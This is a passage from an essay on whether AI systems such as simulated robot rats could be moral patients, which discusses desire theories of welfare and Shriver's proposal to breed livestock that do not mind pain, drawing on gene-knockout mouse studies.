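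The expected number that feel pain is slightly higher for the robots. But identical copies presumably either all feel pain or all feel none, so sparing the robots has a 90% chance of helping nobody, compared with 10% for sparing the rats. With a million copies, the expected number would still be higher for the robots even if she gave them only a 0.1% chance of feeling anything, since it would be 1,000. Long and colleagues point out that a company could run many copies of a system once it had trained one, so such numbers are realistic.

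Most precautions don't require this kind of choice. A programmer can switch off an injury signal that nobody needs without taking anything away from a rat. Other precautions may not help the creature they are meant to protect. Guitchounts anaesthetised GRat44 before killing her with carbon dioxide because he thought choking would be more stressful. Some researchers advise against anaesthetising rats first because they think the handling and anaesthesia are worse for the rat than the gas. He never found out who was right, even though rats' brains are much like ours, and people would have far less evidence to judge by with a robot.

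### Can goals matter without feelings?

Some philosophers think a machine could be a moral patient even if it felt nothing. Long and colleagues take this possibility seriously for what they call robust agents. The simplest of these, intentional agents, use beliefs, desires and intentions together to turn what they perceive into action. On one theory of welfare, your life goes better when you get what you want, whether or not you notice. This would explain why some people think we can harm the dead by ignoring their wishes. If a frustrated desire can harm someone who never experiences the frustration, perhaps it can also harm something that never experiences anything. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that leading theories of mental states and of wellbeing together imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing.

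The lookup-table rat would have no desires, since it only looks up entries in a list. The network rat might have some. If it planned a route to the cheese, met a barrier and tried another way, it would have something that functioned as a desire for cheese. On the desire theory, taking the cheese away might be slightly bad for it.

Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, objects that even if machines can have preferences or knowledge, nothing can be good or bad for them unless they are conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask why consciousness would be required if a person's wellbeing can change without any change in her experience. One answer is that without consciousness there may be no one who can be better or worse off. A woman can become richer without knowing it, but only because she exists to own the money. The example of the dead doesn't much support the case for machine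 welfare, because the people whose wishes we ignore were once conscious. A chess program that loses has failed to reach its goal, but few people think the loss is bad for the program.

Mogensen makes a different case in *Once More Without Feeling*, that an autonomous being could deserve respect for its choices even if nothing were good or bad for it. This is unlikely to apply to a robot only as sophisticated as a rat. Rats pursue goals, but they show little sign of judging those goals by principles, which Long and colleagues' most demanding kind of agent does.

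Kammerer (2022) argues in *Ethics Without Sentience* that if the mind is entirely material, consciousness is probably not especially important morally. We would then have less reason to care whether the robot rat was conscious. But pain would still hurt if it turned out to be a process in the brain, and most people object to pain because it hurts.

### Livestock that don't mind pain

In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, the philosopher Adam Shriver (2009) proposes engineering animals to lack part of their experience so that they suffer less. He argues that if people are going to eat meat from factory farms, it should come from these animals. He would prefer people to give up such meat, but Americans ate 222 pounds of meat each in 2007, up from 190 in 1975, and he saw no sign that persuasion would end factory farming.

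His proposal depends on the difference between sensing a pain and minding it. Morphine often leaves patients feeling pain but minding it less, much as damage to the anterior cingulate cortex does. Damage to the primary somatosensory cortex can do the reverse. One patient with a lesion there reported a vague unpleasant feeling but couldn't say where it was or what it was like.

Two experiments on mice suggested that breeders might get a similar effect by removing genes. Feng Wei and colleagues bred mice without two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, that help strengthen connections in the anterior cingulate cortex after an injury. The mice reacted normally to heat and pressure, but after an injection of formalin they licked the paw much less than usual over the next few hours. The licking returned when the researchers injected the region with a drug that makes up for the missing enzymes. Zhou-Feng Chen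 and colleagues bred mice without another molecule, P311. These mice also reacted normally to heat and pressure, but didn't learn to avoid the place where they had received formalin.

So the mice kept their reflexes but lost some of their ability to learn from harm. Shriver accepts that livestock like this might bruise more, and that any that escaped would be at a severe disadvantage. Chen told him that the mice had survived without complication, at least in their cages. Such animals might lose other abilities too, since mother mammals with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex have stopped responding to the cries of their young. They seem to have lost part of their experience and some of the abilities it supported, unlike a robot rat that does everything a rat does and feels nothing.

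Even that conclusion relies on an inference that could be wrong. Researchers infer that the P311 mice no longer mind pain from the fact that they no longer avoid the place where it happened. An animal that stopped finding pain unpleasant but still avoided the place would be classed as suffering on this test, so the test could never identify an animal that had lost the unpleasantness and kept all its abilities. The mice may also still find pain unpleasant but be unable to learn from it. That error would be worse, because farmers who bred pigs like that would have animals that suffered as much as before and were less able to avoid pain.

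Kazez (2009), in *knock out meat continued*, worries that workers would handle animals more roughly if they believed the animals felt less pain. Shriver shares the worry, since the animals might still feel fear and distress. The Rumpus' *Livestock Without Pain* (2009) quotes Peter Singer's reply that cruelty is not the only thing wrong with intensive farming. Shriver answers those who think farming violates animals' rights by saying that violating their rights without making them suffer is better than doing both.

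The people who care most about animals may also be the most opposed to creating animals that feel no pain. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog describes a survey in which vegetarians and members of animal-protection groups strongly opposed breeding such animals for laboratories. In *Genetically modifying livestock for improved welfare*, Shriver and McConnachie (2018) defend gene editing as better than the status quo but concede that other ways of changing agriculture may be ethically preferable. Shriver already preferred cultured meat in 2009 because it would leave no uncertainty about whether anything was suffering.
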